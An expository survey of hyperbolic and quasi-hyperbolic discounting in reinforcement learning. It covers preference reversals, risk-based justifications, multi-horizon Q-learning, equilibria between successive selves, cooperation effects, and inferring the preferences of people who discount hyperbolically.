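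Self-interested agents can learn independently in Markov potential games, where a single shared function measures how much any agent gains by changing its policy. Etesami summarises results by Cheng and colleagues for the average-reward version of these games. If each agent knows exactly how small changes to its policy affect its average reward, the agents come within ε of a Nash equilibrium after about 1/ε² rounds of policy-gradient updates. If they have to estimate these effects from samples, the number of samples grows with 1/ε⁵, so halving ε takes 32 times as many.

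## Hyperbolic discounting

Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away has the weight

1/(1+kt),

where a larger k means a more impatient agent. If k is 0.2 per day, moving a reward from today to tomorrow lowers its weight by 17 per cent, while moving it from day 30 to day 31 lowers it by less than 3 per cent.

An agent with these weights can change its mind as time passes. Suppose it can have either $100 or, one day later, $110.

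| When the $100 arrives | Value of the $100 | Value of the $110 a day later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 91.67 | $100 |
| In 5 days | 50 | 50 | Either |
| In 30 days | 14.29 | 15.28 | $110 |

Thirty days ahead, the agent plans to wait for the $110, but it prefers the $100 once the $100 is less than five days away. An exponential discounter never switches, because at every delay it prefers the $110 if γ is above 0.909 and the $100 if γ is below that. By the theorem on time consistency, any other weighting that depends only on delay produces such reversals.

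Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is a simpler rule with the same bias towards the present. Its weights are 1, σγ, σγ², σγ³ and so on, where σ is between 0 and 1. Every delayed reward is multiplied by the same extra factor σ, and the weights otherwise fall exponentially. With σ = 0.8 and γ = 0.99, $110 tomorrow is worth about $87 today, so the agent takes $100 today instead. If both payments are in the future, still a day apart, it prefers the $110.

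### Evidence from people and animals

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada et al., 2019) cites many experiments in which people, monkeys, rats and pigeons discounted hyperbolically. *Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Eshwar, Motwani et al., 2024) repeats the economist Richard Thaler's example that most people would take one apple today over two tomorrow, but would take two apples in 51 days over one in 50.

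Not everyone accepts the hyperbola as an accurate model, and Fedus and colleagues cite Alex Kacelnik (1997) and Shane Frederick and colleagues (2002) on the debate. People also discount large rewards less steeply than small ones, so no single k fits all of a person's choices. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, add that most of the studies concern one-off decisions. Such a study can show that a person treats a one-day delay differently if it starts now rather than in a month, but the researcher has to ask again after the month has passed to show that the person abandons plans.

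Hyperbolic choices can even come from an agent that doesn't discount at all. *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* analyses agents that maximise their reward per unit of time. Suppose a bird needs 5 minutes to find each nut and t minutes to crack it, and the nut is worth r. The bird earns r/(5+t) per minute. A nut worth v that needs no cracking would earn it v/5 per minute. The two are equally good if

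v = r/(1+0.2t),

which is hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.2 per minute. If the bird also earns something while it searches, the formula gains a second, linear term for what it gives up by waiting. So an observer could mistake an agent that maximises average reward for a hyperbolic discounter.

### An unknown risk of interruption

Peter Sozou (1998) gives the main argument that hyperbolic weights can be rational. If the agent faces a known, constant risk λ of interruption per unit of time, it receives a reward due after time t with probability e^(−λt). Weighting rewards by this probability is exponential discounting with γ = e^(−λ), the continuation probability discussed earlier.

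Now suppose the risk is constant but the agent doesn't know it. Its beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, which has the density (1/k)e^(−λ/k). Averaging the chance of survival over these beliefs gives the weight

∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1+kt),

where the integral runs over all λ from 0 upwards.

An example with two possible risks shows why the weights fall more and more slowly. Suppose a reward's chance of surviving each step is either 0.5 or 0.9, and the agent thinks both are equally likely. The weights for delays of one, two and three steps are then 0.7, 0.53 and 0.427. The ratio of each weight to the one before it rises from 0.7 to 0.76 to 0.81 and approaches 0.9, because a reward that survives many steps probably has the 0.9 chance of surviving each one.

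An agent that lives through this period should learn the same thing. If it has survived for a time s without interruption, Bayes' rule multiplies its density by e^(−λs). The result is again an exponential distribution, now with mean

k/(1+ks).

For k = 0.2 per day, the expected risk falls to 0.029 after 30 days. At that point $110 tomorrow is worth $106.94, so the agent still prefers it to $100 today and keeps to its plan.

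Sozou's argument therefore justifies hyperbolic weights at a single moment but doesn't justify reversals. A reversal requires the agent to go back to k = 0.2 every morning, as if it had learned nothing from the uneventful days. Resetting k would make sense if each day brought a new, unrelated risk, but then the chance of surviving t days would be (1/(1+k))^t, and the agent should discount exponentially. The argument does explain a milder pattern, in which someone who receives separate offers from different strangers can reasonably start from the original k each time because they have learned nothing about the newest stranger.

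Other beliefs about the risk give other weights. For example, if every risk from 0 to k is equally likely, the weight is (1−e^(−kt))/(kt). Fedus and colleagues also note that the risk may depend on what the agent does, in which case no fixed set of weights can represent it. In a Markov game, the risk may also depend on what other agents do, since a trading partner is more likely to leave after being cheated.

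### Why ordinary Q-learning fails

Q-learning relies on the relation G = r₀ + γG′, where G′ is the return counted from the next step. With hyperbolic weights, no single number can replace γ. Suppose k is 0.2 and the only reward is 1, arriving one step from now. Then G′ is 1 and G is 0.833, so G/G′ is 0.833. If the same reward arrives 31 steps from now, G′ is 0.143 and G is 0.139, so the ratio is 0.972. An agent can't compute G from r₀ and G′ alone, because it also needs to know when the later rewards arrive.

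The ratio also gets closer and closer to 1 at longer delays, so the contraction argument for value iteration fails.

The total can be infinite as well, as it was for a reward of 1 at every step. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that this depends on the agent's beliefs about very small risks. They use a gamma distribution, which gives the weight

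1/(1+t/b)^a.

Setting a = 1 and b = 1/k gives the ordinary hyperbolic weight. If a is greater than 1 and rewards are bounded, the discounted total is always finite, because the density then falls to zero as the risk approaches zero. With a = 2 and b = 10, the expected risk at the start is still 0.2, but a steady reward of 1 per unit of time is worth 10 instead of infinity.

Backward induction still works if the task has a known last step and the agent measures every delay from the start of the task. *Decoupling Time and Risk* takes this approach, multiplying the next value at each step by the ratio for that step. For k = 1, the ratio rises from 1/2 at the first step to 10/11 at the tenth. The agent has to know which step it is on, but its preferences don't reverse, because a reward's weight depends only on the step at which it arrives.

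### Averaging over many discount factors

Fedus and colleagues found a way to keep using Q-learning. It starts from the identity

∫ γ^(kt) dγ = 1/(1+kt), with γ running from 0 to 1.

For k = 1, this means the average of γᵗ over all discount factors is 1 at no delay, 1/2 after one step and 1/3 after two. The hyperbolic value of a fixed policy is therefore an average of exponential values, one for each discount factor γᵏ. Each exponential value satisfies an ordinary one-step relation, so the agent can learn it with standard methods. In practice, a neural network learns the values for a limited number of discount factors, and a weighted sum of them approximates the integral.

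The largest of these discount factors has to stay below 1 to keep learning stable, and this changes the objective. If k is 1 and the integral stops at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has only 36 per cent of its hyperbolic weight, and a reward of 1 at every step is worth 4.6 in total instead of infinity. Stopping at 0.999 raises the total to 6.9. For tasks without an end, the values are therefore finite but depend on where the designer stops the integral.

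A second difficulty is that the identity holds for one fixed policy, while Q-learning estimates the value of acting well from the next step on. If each discount factor has its own table or network output, the best next action can differ between them. Suppose k is 1 and an agent can either take a reward of 0.6 now or move on to a fork. At the fork, one step later, it can take 1 at once or 3 after four more steps. Both branches have a hyperbolic value of 0.5 (1/2 and 3/6), so the agent should take the 0.6. But at the fork, the reward of 1 has the higher discounted value for discount factors below 0.76, and the 3 does for higher ones. If the better branch is chosen separately for each discount factor, the average value of moving on is 0.69, so the agent wrongly moves on.

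The value of 0.69 would be correct if the agent learned the true risk on reaching the fork. In general, averaging separately optimised values gives the return of an agent that learns the risk immediately after its first action. This average may overestimate, but never underestimate, what an uninformed agent can earn.

Fedus and colleagues first tested their approximation on Pathworld, a task where this problem can't arise because the agent makes only one choice. Path number i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i at the end. In each run, the agent faced an unknown risk of dying, which the simulator drew from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05. The mean squared error of the predicted path values was 0.002 with hyperbolic weights and at least 0.566 with a single discount factor.

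That comparison favours the method, because the agent's assumptions about the risk were exactly right. When its k was 0.025 instead of 0.05, the error was 0.814. When the risk came from a uniform distribution, the error was 0.235 with hyperbolic weights and 0.266 with γ = 0.975. An agent with γ = 0.975 also chose the best path in the original test, even though its predicted values were wrong.

In 2019, Fedus and colleagues added hyperbolic discounting to Rainbow, a strong agent at the time, and tested it on Atari games, then the usual benchmark for such methods. It did better than the original Rainbow on 14 of 19 games, with three runs per game. A second version learned the same values but chose its actions using a single exponential discount factor. It did nearly as well, and the difference between the two versions was not significant. The improvement apparently came from learning to predict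 rewards over many horizons, which helps a network form useful features.

A later paper is more favourable to acting on non-exponential weights. *Non-exponential Reward Discounting in Reinforcement Learning* (Ali, 2023) reports experiments in randomly generated environments in which the weights used to choose actions affected performance, and learning over several horizons was not enough by itself.

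The Atari agent also kept the same mixture of discount factors throughout an episode. *Decoupling Time and Risk* explains that this resets the agent's "time zero" at every step, so it makes plans that it later doesn't follow. Instead, after the agent has survived t steps, each discount factor's initial weight should be multiplied by that factor to the power t, like the weights of the principals with different discount factors in an earlier section. High discount factors then gradually dominate the mixture, and the resulting weights agree with Bayes' rule. The paper reports that this correction improved performance on Atari games.

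### A method in continuous time

Schultheis and colleagues avoid the mixture by making time an input to the value function. They work in continuous time, where h(t) is the expected risk at time t for an agent that has survived so far. If the state changes without randomness, the best value V satisfies

h(t) V = max over actions of [ reward per unit of time + rate at which V is changing ].

The left side is the expected loss from interruption, and the right side is what the agent gains by continuing. With the gamma distribution above, h(t) = a/(b+t). For a = 2, b = 10 and a steady reward of 1, the solution is V = 10 + t. The left side is then 2/(10+t) × (10+t) = 2, and the right side is 1 + 1 = 2. The steady reward is worth 10 at the start and 40 after 30 units of time, because the agent has learned that its environment is fairly safe.

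For harder problems, a neural network estimates V from the state and the time. Training repeatedly picks random states and times, measures the gap between the two sides of the equation, and adjusts the network to reduce it. The full equation also has a term for random changes of state. The method needs a model of the rewards and of how the state changes, so it doesn't learn purely from experience. Schultheis and colleagues tried it on two simulated problems.

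### A game between successive selves

If an agent does measure delay from the present and reset its weights at every step, its plans may fail. There are three ways it can deal with this:

- *Ignore it.* A naive agent makes the best plan now and assumes that it will follow the plan later.
- *Bind itself.* A precommitted agent makes the best plan now and has some way to force itself to follow it.
- *Foresee it.* A sophisticated agent predicts what it will really do later and chooses its best action given that prediction.

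Eshwar and colleagues use an example with two states, σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.8. In state 1 the agent has two actions, which we can call "advance" and "coast". Advancing pays nothing and leads to state 2. Coasting pays 2 but reaches state 2 only half the time, and otherwise the agent stays in state 1. State 2 pays 17 and leads back to state 1. From state 1, the returns are

| Plan | Return |
|---|---|
| Coast once, then always advance | 19.00 |
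| Always advance | 18.89 |
| Toss a fair coin at every visit to state 1 | 18.00 |
| Always coast | 16.71 |

The naive agent coasts, intending to advance from then on. At its next visit to state 1 it makes the same plan, so it always coasts and gets the worst return in the table. The precommitted agent coasts once and then advances, for a return of 19.00.

With quasi-hyperbolic weights, a precommitted agent's plan is easy to find. Every reward after the first has an ordinary exponential weight multiplied by the same constant σ, so after the first step the agent should follow the optimal policy for discount factor γ. *Teaching Precommitted Agents* (2025) develops methods for learning the values and policies of such agents from experience.

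The sophisticated agent can't settle on always advancing, because if it expects to advance later, coasting now is worth 19.00 and advancing only 18.89. It can't settle on always coasting either, because if it expects to coast later, advancing now is worth 16.86 and coasting only 16.71. It is as if a different player, usually called a "self", chose the action at each step, with the same rewards but a different present moment. In the stationary equilibrium, every self advances with probability 1/2, which makes both actions worth exactly 18.00. The agent avoids the worst outcome by anticipating its later choices, but it earns less than it would if it could commit to them. If σ is above about 0.53, the selves always advance, and if it is below about 0.47, they always coast.

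Lattimore and Hutter applied the same idea to agents with any time-inconsistent weights. They treat the agent as a sequence of players, one per step, and prove that under mild conditions these players have a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The procrastinating agent described earlier counted only the current and next rewards, and waited forever for a growing payment. If it anticipates its later choices, then in one equilibrium it stops at any even-numbered step and waits at any odd-numbered one. Waiting at an even step would bring no reward within the two steps it counts, because its next self would wait too, so it stops at step 2 and gets 2/3. In another equilibrium, odd and even are swapped, and it stops at once for 1/2. A single agent can therefore face the same problem of choosing between equilibria that a group does.

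*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) takes the same approach to discount factors that change over time, treating each step as a separate decision maker with its own fixed discount factor.

Eshwar and colleagues propose an algorithm that learns a stationary equilibrium between the selves when the agent doesn't know the rewards and transitions. It uses a one-step relation that quasi-hyperbolic values, unlike hyperbolic ones, do satisfy. On average, for a fixed policy,

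Q(s, a) = r + γQ(s′, a′) − (1−σ)γr′,

where r′ is the next reward. The value Q(s′, a′) counts r′ in full, because it is immediate at that point. From one step earlier, r′ should have the weight σγ instead of γ, and the last term removes the excess. For advancing in the coin-tossing equilibrium, this gives 0 + 0.8 × 31 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 17 = 18, where 31 is the value of state 2.

In each round, the algorithm does two things for every state and action:

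1. It samples a next state and a next action from the current policy, and moves its estimate of Q part of the way towards the right-hand side above.
2. It raises the action's probability if the action's estimate is above the average for that state, and lowers it otherwise.

The probabilities adjust faster than the value estimates. Eshwar and colleagues prove that if the algorithm settles on a policy and a set of values, the policy is an equilibrium between the selves, but they don't prove that it always settles. In a simulated shop with random daily demand and room for two items, the algorithm found several equilibria.

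### Hyperbolic agents in games and teams

Hyperbolic weights can make cooperation stable between agents that look very impatient. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma used throughout, an agent that defects against grim trigger gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round. An exponential agent with γ = 1/6 defects, because cooperation requires a γ of at least 1/2. A hyperbolic agent with k = 5 also gives the next round a weight of 1/6, but it cooperates. The sum of its weights for later rounds (1/6, 1/11, 1/16 and so on) grows without limit, so the punishment eventually outweighs any gain, in this case after 111 rounds. The agent faces the same comparison in every later round, so it has no reason to defect then either.

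Quasi-hyperbolic weights have the opposite effect. The later losses have a total weight of σγ/(1−γ), which must be at least 1 for cooperation to be stable. An exponential agent with γ = 0.6 cooperates, since 0.6/0.4 is 1.5. A quasi-hyperbolic agent with the same γ and σ = 0.5 defects, since the total is only 0.75. The effect of present bias on cooperation therefore depends on how the weights behave at long delays.

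These calculations concern equilibria, and there is little evidence about whether hyperbolic discounting helps agents learn to cooperate. Most of it comes from Ali. In 2023 Ali proposed that each member of a team draw its own risk, and therefore its own discount factor, from a distribution at the start of each episode. Ali hypothesized that mixing short-sighted and far-sighted members would make the team's policy more robust to unknown risks. Ali's 2024 dissertation, *Non-exponential reward discounting in deep reinforcement learning*, applies hyperbolic discounting to multi-agent systems. Its abstract reports "the potential for improved cooperation among agents" but gives no tasks, baselines or effect size.

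In the 2023 design, too, each agent discounts exponentially during an episode, and only the average of the team's weights over many draws is hyperbolic. Any benefit could come from diversity within the team, from learning over several horizons, or from hyperbolic preferences. An experiment to separate these would need a control like the one on Atari, in which agents learn the same set of values but act on a single discount factor.

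A 2025 conference submission, *Hyperbolic Discounting in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, defines a "Hazardous Markov Game", in which a team shares one reward and a distribution of risks replaces γ. But its experiments use a grid of four rooms and the Atari game Pong, and don't test cooperation between separate agents. It reports that hyperbolic discounting did better in about half of the scenarios. It shows these results as learning curves and doesn't state the size of the gains.

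### Modelling hyperbolic people

Even if an artificial agent discounts exponentially, it may have to interact with people who don't. Moore and colleagues study a program that encourages a person to reach a goal, such as doing physiotherapy, when a smaller, nearer reward tempts them away. The program can intervene to make the person temporarily more patient, for a small penalty. To choose when to intervene, it needs a model of how the person discounts.

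Moore and colleagues compare a hyperbolic model with an exponential one that uses γ = 1/(1+k). This is the weight the hyperbolic model gives to a reward one step away, where the person is most impatient, so the exponential model never overestimates the person's patience. They prove that in a simplified version of the task, a program that uses the exponential model never misses an intervention the person needs, provided it assumes that interventions are as effective as possible. It sometimes intervenes unnecessarily.

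Both models were tested on 1,000 random tasks with 8 to 20 states. The simulated people discounted hyperbolically, with k between 0.1 and 5. When the program knew how actions changed the state, it did as well with the hyperbolic model as with perfect knowledge. When it had to learn this during 100 episodes, it earned more reward with the exponential model. The hyperbolic model predicted the people's values more accurately, but its occasional errors more often led the program to withhold a needed intervention. It also took several orders of magnitude more computation.

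This result doesn't show that exponential models of people are better in general. The exponential model was conservative because it underestimated patience and assumed the strongest possible effect from each intervention, while the hyperbolic model used the true effect. Being conservative helped because missed interventions led to large losses. A hyperbolic model with a similar safety margin might have done as well. The simulated people also never revised their plans, so the experiment didn't include preference reversals.

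A program may also need to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Schultheis and colleagues show how to estimate the parameters of a discount function from recorded decisions. Inferring the rewards is harder, because different combinations of rewards and discounting can produce the same behaviour. In the two-state example, an observer who sees someone always coast and assumes exponential discounting with γ = 0.8 will conclude that the reward for coasting is at least 3.78. But the naive agent also always coasts, although its reward for coasting is only 2 and it plans to advance later.

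*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, 2024) proves that this problem is general. When an agent doesn't discount exponentially, its behaviour alone usually doesn't reveal enough about its rewards to identify the policy that would be best for it. More observations of the same kind don't help, so the observer needs another source of information, such as what people say about their plans.
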